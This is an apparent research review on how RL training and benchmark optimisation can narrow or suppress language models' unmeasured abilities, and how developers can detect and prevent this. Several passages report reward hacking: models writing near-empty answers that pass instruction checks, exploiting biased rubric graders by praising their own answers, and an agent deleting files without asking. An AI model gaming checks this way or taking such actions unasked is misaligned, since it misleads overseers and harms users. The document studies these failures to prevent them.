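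Much of the loss came from training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues point out that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it in 256, so further practice on it can't widen the model's range. When they trained mostly on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks, and pass@1 still rose by 2.5 to 12.7 points. They used only 7-billion-parameter models and one training set. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite about timing, that the range narrows early and prolonged training can widen it.

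RLVR may also widen the range of problems that agents can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed one search to build on another. After training, the model could solve five questions it couldn't solve before, and could no longer solve one. This could easily be chance, since the same model gained three and lost three on mathematics problems unrelated to its training. A comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems gives stronger evidence. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

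### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, investigated what happens to the solutions that a model stops finding during training, using a number game in which a program can list every valid solution. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as $4 \times 7 - 9 + 5$ or as $4 \times 9 - 7 - 5$. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

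Asking the model to use a different method raised that share only to 12.5%. The researchers then supplied the first number and operation of a particular kind of solution, such as "4 ×". With this help, the model completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without it. At step 50, the figure with the same help had been only 11.3%. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

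The model could no longer solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even in 2,048 attempts each. But when the researchers inserted a workable first step into its failed attempts at these problems, it completed a solution 17.6% of the time. So a model can fail both the prompting and the sampling tests and still have the ability. To get the solution, though, a user would have to know how it begins.

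Blending some of the later model's layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering accuracy on single attempts. Other training recipes may avoid the problem. Zhou and Li found that RLVR raised average pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which had already had instruction tuning and preference training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from training in which a teacher guided the model on problems near the limit of its ability.

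RLVR can therefore narrow a model's range, but the narrowing depends on the training recipe, and much of it seems to be suppression. The experiments by Palit and colleagues give better evidence of erasure, because the slow decline of individual facts remained after they removed the shift that hid the facts.

### Scores that rise together

A reader could accept these results and still doubt that erosion matters much in practice. New models are better than old ones at most things people try, including some that developers had apparently neglected, such as writing, which is clearer in Claude Opus 5.5. If most tasks depend on one general ability, optimising for benchmarks should improve unmeasured abilities too.

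Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. For pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, the median was still 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models.

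These correlations allow many exceptions. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that in about a quarter of model pairs, the model that does better on one benchmark does worse on the other. The spread of release dates also inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In the analysis that found the single factor, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which probably made the factor look stronger.

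A common factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so raising it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds produce similar benchmark scores, but the analysis also found a weaker second factor, on which Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest. These models were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI considers slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, we should expect developers to neglect abilities that nobody measures, but those abilities would erode only if something else, such as drift or a penalty, made them worse.

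### Does training on one ability improve others?

Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others are more informative than correlations. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any of four subjects raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by about 20 points. But its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on logic and puzzles.

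Training on other subjects helps surprisingly much with mathematics, and part of the gain is probably an ability the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In short training runs, most of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning. If training on puzzles teaches a model to present its final answer properly, its mathematics score will rise even if it learns no new mathematics.

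Larger models can benefit too. *ROSS* (2026) retrained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on selected parts of the model's own earlier attempts. Retraining it on mathematics raised every coding and instruction-following score in the comparison. Retraining it on code lowered one mathematics competition score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

The same training can also help one model and harm another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in only some of them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data had opposite effects on a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model in many other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning made the Gemma model worse at everything outside its training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize*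 (2025) likewise found that models trained only on mathematics kept their other skills better under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

So a developer can't infer from a rising mathematics score that all of a model's other abilities are improving, but these studies don't show that those abilities generally decline either.

### What would count against erosion?

However, a common factor among measured abilities is not direct evidence about unmeasured ones. Most of the benchmarks in these analyses have answers that a program can check, whereas the abilities most at risk are hard to score. An average score can also hide a specific loss, as Harmon and colleagues' counts of forgotten items show.

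This reply is right, but it has limits. Each new benchmark measures something that nobody measured before, so its first results are evidence about unmeasured abilities in general. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. If new tests of tact, restraint and clarity kept ranking models in the same order as coding tests, it would become harder to argue that the remaining unmeasured abilities are different. This check would have to avoid favouring benchmarks on which leading models do badly, since those attract the most attention.

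The reply becomes unfalsifiable if its defender responds to each good result by pointing to some other ability that nobody has tested. To avoid this, a claim of erosion should name the ability, the optimised score, the starting checkpoint and the size of the expected fall before anyone runs the test. For example, somebody might predict that 2,000 steps of training on a coding reward will make a model at least five percentage points less likely to ask a necessary question. Any of these results would then count against erosion in that case:

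- The model asks as often as before, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a five-point fall.
- The model asks less often, but so does a copy trained for just as long without the coding reward.
- A short reminder in the prompt brings the questions back, which would make it suppression.

The claim that an ability is only suppressed is hard to disprove, because someone can always say that a better prompt or more samples would have revealed it. Researchers could fix the number of prompts, samples and retraining examples in advance, and treat any ability that doesn't return within those limits as lost for practical purposes.

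Testing the broader claim that optimising for benchmarks usually erodes unmeasured abilities would require measuring many such abilities. Independent researchers could list 20 before a training stage and keep their tests secret from the developers. Afterwards, they would compare the trained model with both its starting checkpoint and the copy trained without the benchmark reward. If most of the abilities held steady or improved, the claim would be wrong for that stage, even if two or three fell. If 15 or more fell below both the checkpoint and the copy, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since this would happen only about 2% of the time if the abilities were independent and each as likely to fall as not. But abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on several models before drawing a general conclusion.

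## How to detect and prevent the loss

Researchers studying erosion can settle their tests and margins in advance, but a company has to look for losses while it is still changing the model, and the results tend to influence what it changes next. Even a good check can therefore become another score to optimise. The table lists five checks and how each fails once people optimise for it.

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | What happens once it is a target |
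|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed early checkpoint as a reference | Slow declines that a comparison with the last version misses | Running every test on an extra model | Teams swap the reference for an easier one, or train the model to copy its faults |
| Item-by-item comparison | Losses that equal gains hide in an average | Saving every answer, and larger test sets | Training protects the listed items and perhaps nothing else |
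| Tests reserved from all decisions | Overfitting to the tests that guided development | A new set after each use | A team that delays a release over a bad result has used the test for a decision |
| Samples of real use | Failures on requests that no test author thought of | Privacy safeguards and people to label answers | Training on similar requests raises the score but may not help with unfamiliar ones |
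| Expert review without a score sheet | Faults that nobody planned to measure | Skilled people's time | Reviewers learn what managers want to hear, and training favours whatever impresses reviewers |

### Comparing a model with its past

A reference checkpoint helps only if the developer tests more than the usual abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 52 measures before and after further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval. But its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

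The same study gave models tasks with missing information. After instruction tuning on legal data, the models refused more of these tasks, so Llama models complied 17.5% less often and Gemma models 54.9% less often. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot while its standard benchmark scores barely move. Someone still has to decide whether each change is a loss. *CapTrack*, for example, counts shorter answers as a decline, but many users would welcome them.

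For habits like these, the reference should be the first checkpoint that can hold a conversation, usually the one after instruction tuning.

Harmon and colleagues count the items that a model forgets, and this count is more useful when compared with the most that the model could have forgotten. If a model gets a share $a$ of items right on a test with $k$ options per question, they estimate that it knows a share $(ka-1)/(k-1)$ without guessing. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions would know about 20% of the answers, so forgetting the answers to 10% of the items would remove half of its knowledge. For a model that scores 80%, the same loss would be about a seventh. Harmon and colleagues also suggest penalising forgotten items during training. That might work, but the developer would then need different items to test whether the protection extends beyond the ones used in training.

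*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) shows how to reserve a test. It compared six checkpoints on a development set, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test set. The final result was informative because it could not affect the choice. For the same reason, a developer who gets a poor result on a reserved test can use it only to guide the next model, and will need a new test to evaluate that model.

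Real requests can reveal failures that no test author foresaw. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech built a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly requests to its internal AI service. Many requests came from templates with different details filled in, so a random sample contained many near-duplicates. The team grouped requests by template and made the number drawn from each group proportional to the square root of the group's size. A template with 10,000 requests therefore supplied ten times as many as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

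Grading open-ended answers was harder. When an AI judge compared two answers, its agreement with experts was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grading methods suited to each type of task raised agreement to 0.72.

T-Tech also trained its model on internal requests, after removing any that overlapped with the benchmark. The deployed model scored 69.6 on the benchmark, compared with 66.8 for a public version trained the same way without the internal data. The two did about equally well on the other tests. The gain is useful to T-Tech, whose staff send requests like these, but it is little evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar ones. Some failures may also never appear in the logs, because people stop asking for things that a model does badly.

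### Private, randomised benchmarks

A company can hide tests from its own engineers, but an outside evaluator has a harder problem because developers profit from doing well on whatever it measures. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between one evaluator and one developer, each of whom knows only some of the tasks that matter to society.

The evaluator first announces how it will pick tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model that it expects to score highest. Finally, the evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score. What the evaluator really wants is a model $\theta$ with a high value of

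$$u(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the model's score on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is how much the task matters to society. The weights $\mu(f)$ add up to 1.

Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out can't guarantee the best model. Suppose the set covers coding and factual knowledge. One model does best on both, while another does slightly worse but asks before it deletes a customer's records. If society cares enough about the records, the second model is better, but the developer will build the first. Somebody could describe a missing task like this for any published set. The theorem doesn't show that every fixed set does much harm, because the missing task in the proof matters more than all the published ones together.

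The alternative is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random. The developer's best strategy is then to build the model with the highest average score over all the tasks it can imagine, weighting each by how likely it is to come up. If those weights are $\tilde\pi(f)$, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |\mu(f) - \tilde\pi(f)|$$

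where $B$ is the most that two models' scores on a single task can differ. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from what society needs.

Suppose society gives coding a weight of 50%, factual questions 30% and clarifying questions 20%, but the developer expects 60%, 35% and 5%. The distance is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15, which is 0.15. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.6. That is a weak guarantee, although a tighter proof would halve it. (The loss can't exceed $B$ times the sum of the differences between the weights, and that sum is twice the distance.)

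In practice, the theorem means that keeping tests secret makes a developer prepare for tests that may not exist. A developer who suspects that the evaluator will test whether a model asks clarifying questions has a reason to train for this, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing it.

### Noisy scores and leaked tasks

A score based on one task is extremely noisy. If a model passes half of all tasks, the standard error is 50 percentage points. With 10 tasks it falls to about 16 points, but the developer then learns more about what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues show that after $m$ tasks have become known, the loss is at most

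$$4B\,\frac{m}{m+|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that matter. They assume that the developer starts with the right expectations and shifts them towards the tasks it sees. The table shows the bound for 1,000 tasks, with 10 revealed in each round.

| Round | Tasks revealed | Largest possible loss, as a share of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4% |
| 5 | 50 | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 36% |
| 20 | 200 | 67% |
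| 33 | 330 | 99% |
| 34 | 340 | 101% |

The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound is useless once the developer has seen about a third of the tasks. With the tighter proof, the bound would become useless after 1,000 tasks, in round 100. Revealing 100 tasks per round would reduce the standard error to about 5 points, but the bound in the table would then become useless in the fourth round.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding gaps in its tests, through user complaints or audits, and shift weight towards them. If it replaces a tenth of the weight in each round, the part of the bound that comes from the evaluator's original bias shrinks to about 12% of its starting size after 20 rounds, though imperfect corrections leave some error.

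They also derive how many tasks to reveal per round to minimise the sum of the score's variance and the bound on the loss. For 1,000 tasks, that rate of correction and a model that passes half of them, the best number is about five. The standard error would then be about 22 points, which is too large to choose between most models. Anyone who needs a usable ranking would have to reveal more tasks than that or correct the tests faster. Fast correction is difficult, since Stanford's HELM project added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

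Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator 90 of the 400 tasks, which covered only four of those skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks were published. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible model.

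Over repeated rounds without correction, the loss grew steadily, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, it peaked and then fell. Even without correction, it stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is very pessimistic for this case. But no company took part, and the simulation gave each model a fixed budget to divide between skills, so it assumed the competition between skills that makes narrow training harm the others.

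Keeping test questions secret can't protect an ability that nobody has thought of, because the developer gives that ability no weight and so has no reason to train for it. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, and a developer who doubts a poor score can't examine the questions.

### Limiting drift and replaying old data

Preventing the loss during training is usually less work than repairing it afterwards. One approach is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

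How far a model drifted from its original behaviour on the new task's prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a toy experiment with images. Developers can therefore measure drift to get an early warning of forgetting without testing old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning, and attributes this to training on the model's own outputs rather than to a drift penalty.

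However, a limit on overall drift can still allow one habit to change a lot. In the hypothetical example at the start, an assistant went from asking about 70 of 100 ambiguous requests to asking about only 55. If nothing else in its answers changed, the KL divergence, the usual measure of drift, would be only about 0.05 per answer. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 per token, and a limit at that level would not protect the habit.

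Stronger penalties have their own drawbacks. In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. It also cancelled a benefit of the training, which had made reward hacking rarer than in the starting model. The underlying problem, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, is that the penalty depends on what the starting model did and not on what is correct, so it preserves bad behaviour as well as good.

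Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it, while Kimi K2 was trained with it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The paper got better results than either approach by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward.

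Replay, which mixes earlier data into later training, is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It may also help with the new task. The same paper reports that Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), made mid-training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient by replaying general text.

A developer who doesn't have the original data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama model only the start-of-text marker, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as a retelling of Cinderella. The penalty on changed predictions, which almost eliminated forgetting, worked equally well on these passages and on Olmo 3's data. But ordinary next-word training on Olmo 3's data caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model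 had to learn a new style of text as well as the new task.

This may explain why Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from general instruction data, which other people and models had written. The content of the replayed text also matters. Passages like the Cinderella story would probably do little to preserve clarifying questions, so a developer would need to replay conversations that contain such questions. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of targeting. The team mixed some of the original post-training data with new examples from the unmodified model, and could aim the new examples at abilities such as chat and following instructions.

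### Varied targets, better rewards and early stopping

Selecting pretraining text for a varied set of 39 benchmarks also helped with ten others, but varied rewards are harder to combine. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two checkable rewards at once, its instruction-following score rose from 0.731 to 0.801, but its score for using software functions fell from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a general quality reward restored the use of functions, but instruction following fell to 0.687, below its starting score.

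Training on one checkable reward at a time also produced shortcuts. The model that T-Tech trained to follow instructions learned to write nearly empty answers that passed the checks. The team stopped this by penalising passing answers if a reward model scored them below the average score of a stronger model's answers to the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues solved a similar problem without a reward model by giving a bonus to answers that remained likely replies to the request.

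The model that T-Tech trained to use functions learned to call one whenever it was unclear whether it should. The team fixed this by adding requests for which none of the available functions was relevant. A similar method might teach an assistant when to hold back, if the developer can write enough examples where holding back is right.

Quality signals can also go wrong. When T-Tech adapted its reward model to its staff's preferences, the resulting language model wrote longer answers (362 tokens on average instead of 286) that scored lower. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) limits this risk by keeping the reward model's scores within ranges set by the checker, so polish shouldn't outweigh correctness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased graders that used rubrics, and models learned to exploit those biases, first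 through tone and word choice and later by praising their own answers.

If a reward has a flaw, the developer can stop training before the model exploits it too far, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which the proxy reward is $1-e^{-\theta}$ and the true value is $1-e^{-\theta}-0.15\,\theta$, where $\theta$ grows during training. The proxy rises from 0.847 at step 10 to 0.969 at step 60, while the true value falls from 0.565 to 0.449. Stopping when the proxy levelled off gave an average true value of 0.547, slightly below its peak, but the loss would be larger if the harm grew faster.

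*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a rule for stopping training needs protected evidence about the real task. Developers also have to collect that evidence often enough for it to be useful. In the artificial workload of *EvalStop* (2026), testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found reward hacking produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than those produced with a drift penalty. A test used to decide when to stop influences the final model, so the developer needs a different test to measure the result.

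### Merging models

Developers can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with those of an earlier version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On GPQA, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 29.1% of questions correctly, with an average gap of 32 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. A blend of 70% instruction-tuned model and 30% base model answered 33.0% correctly, and the gap fell to 6.5 points. Blending also restored some variety in creative writing, but toxic output increased as the base model's share grew.

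Other teams have had less success. Harmon and colleagues found that adding even a little of the base model made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. Thede and colleagues found a steady trade-off, in which a larger share of the original model meant less forgetting but also less of the new legal skill. They saw the same trade-off with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Marek and colleagues found that their model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

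Merging worked better when T-Tech used it to combine new skills. The company trained separate models for general quality, instruction following and functions, then merged them. The only joint training run that did about as well started from a model already trained for general quality and needed 1.7 times the budget. Scores on T-Tech's own benchmark ranged from 65.1 to 69.0, depending on the order of merging.

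Merging may be especially risky for habits that nobody deliberately trained. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used models that had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had also become harmful on unrelated topics. When a harmless model made up 40% of a blend with one of these models, the blend kept 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broader harm. When both models had the broader habit, blends kept 83–96% of it. These were harmful behaviours in small add-ons, so useful habits may behave differently. But if an assistant asks clarifying questions only as a by-product of other training, a developer should check that it still asks them after merging it with a model that doesn't.

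### Letting reviewers block a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let qualitative concerns block a launch. Such a rule needs some structure, because with that update managers had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against the good scores. OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to an "alpha" test and give feedback before launch.

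One could object that unscored judgement is slow, biased and easy to overrule. Reviewers need days where automated tests need hours. They may dislike a new model just because it is unfamiliar, and people whose jobs depend on a launch may keep their doubts to themselves. All of this is true of a veto that rests on general impressions, but a company can reduce each problem with a few rules:

- Reviewers write down their concerns before they see any scores.
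- A concern holds the release for a fixed time, perhaps three days, while the team looks for evidence.
- Other reviewers compare the old and new versions in 30 conversations without knowing which is which. If the versions were equally good, a preference at least as lopsided as 21 to 9 would occur only about 4% of the time.
- A manager who overrules a concern signs a written reason, and the company later checks the concern against users' complaints.

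The last rule would also let the company measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. If most concerns turned out to be wrong, it could shorten the hold. A rare but serious fault may not appear in thirty conversations, so an even result shouldn't automatically cancel a specific concern, such as a report that an agent deleted files without asking.

### A plan for clarifying questions

Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to keep asking when a request leaves out something important.

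1. Before the next training stage, the team saves the instruction-tuned checkpoint as a permanent reference. It decides that the new model may ask about at most 5 percentage points fewer of the ambiguous requests, and at most 5 points more of the clear ones.
2. Engineers take 1,000 ambiguous requests from anonymised logs and write a clear twin for each, which supplies the missing fact. The twins expose a model that asks about everything. At ten minutes a pair, this takes about 170 hours. The team uses 500 pairs for monitoring and seals the rest.
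3. During training, the team runs the monitoring pairs on the reference and the new model, with and without a reminder to ask. A grader records whether each model asks about the missing fact, guesses or refuses, since a refusal doesn't help the user. Two engineers check 100 of the verdicts by hand.
4. Before release, somebody outside the training team runs the sealed pairs once. Reviewers also hold 30 blind conversations in which they answer the model's questions, to see whether it makes good use of the replies.
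5. After release, the sealed pairs join the monitoring set, and engineers write new ones from recent requests and complaints.

Five hundred pairs are enough for these limits. If the new model stops asking in 10% of cases and starts asking in another 5%, a test with about 470 ambiguous requests would detect the resulting five-point fall 80% of the time. If the new model asks as often as before overall but 50 of the 500 results change, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, small enough to rule out a five-point fall.

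Suppose the reference model asks about the missing fact in 350 of the 500 ambiguous monitoring requests, and the new model asks in only 300. The new model has stopped asking in 80 cases and started in 30, which is far too uneven to be chance. With the reminder, the reference model asks in 380 cases and the new model in 374, so most of the loss is suppression. The team can try adding the reminder to the system prompt, then check the clear twins to make sure the assistant hasn't started asking needless questions.

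If the reminder had not helped, the team would train a copy without the coding reward to check whether the reward caused the loss. It could then repeat the stage with the reference model's own conversations mixed into the training data, including some in which that model asked a good question. Whichever remedy it chose, the team would test the result on the monitoring pairs and keep the sealed pairs for the release decision.
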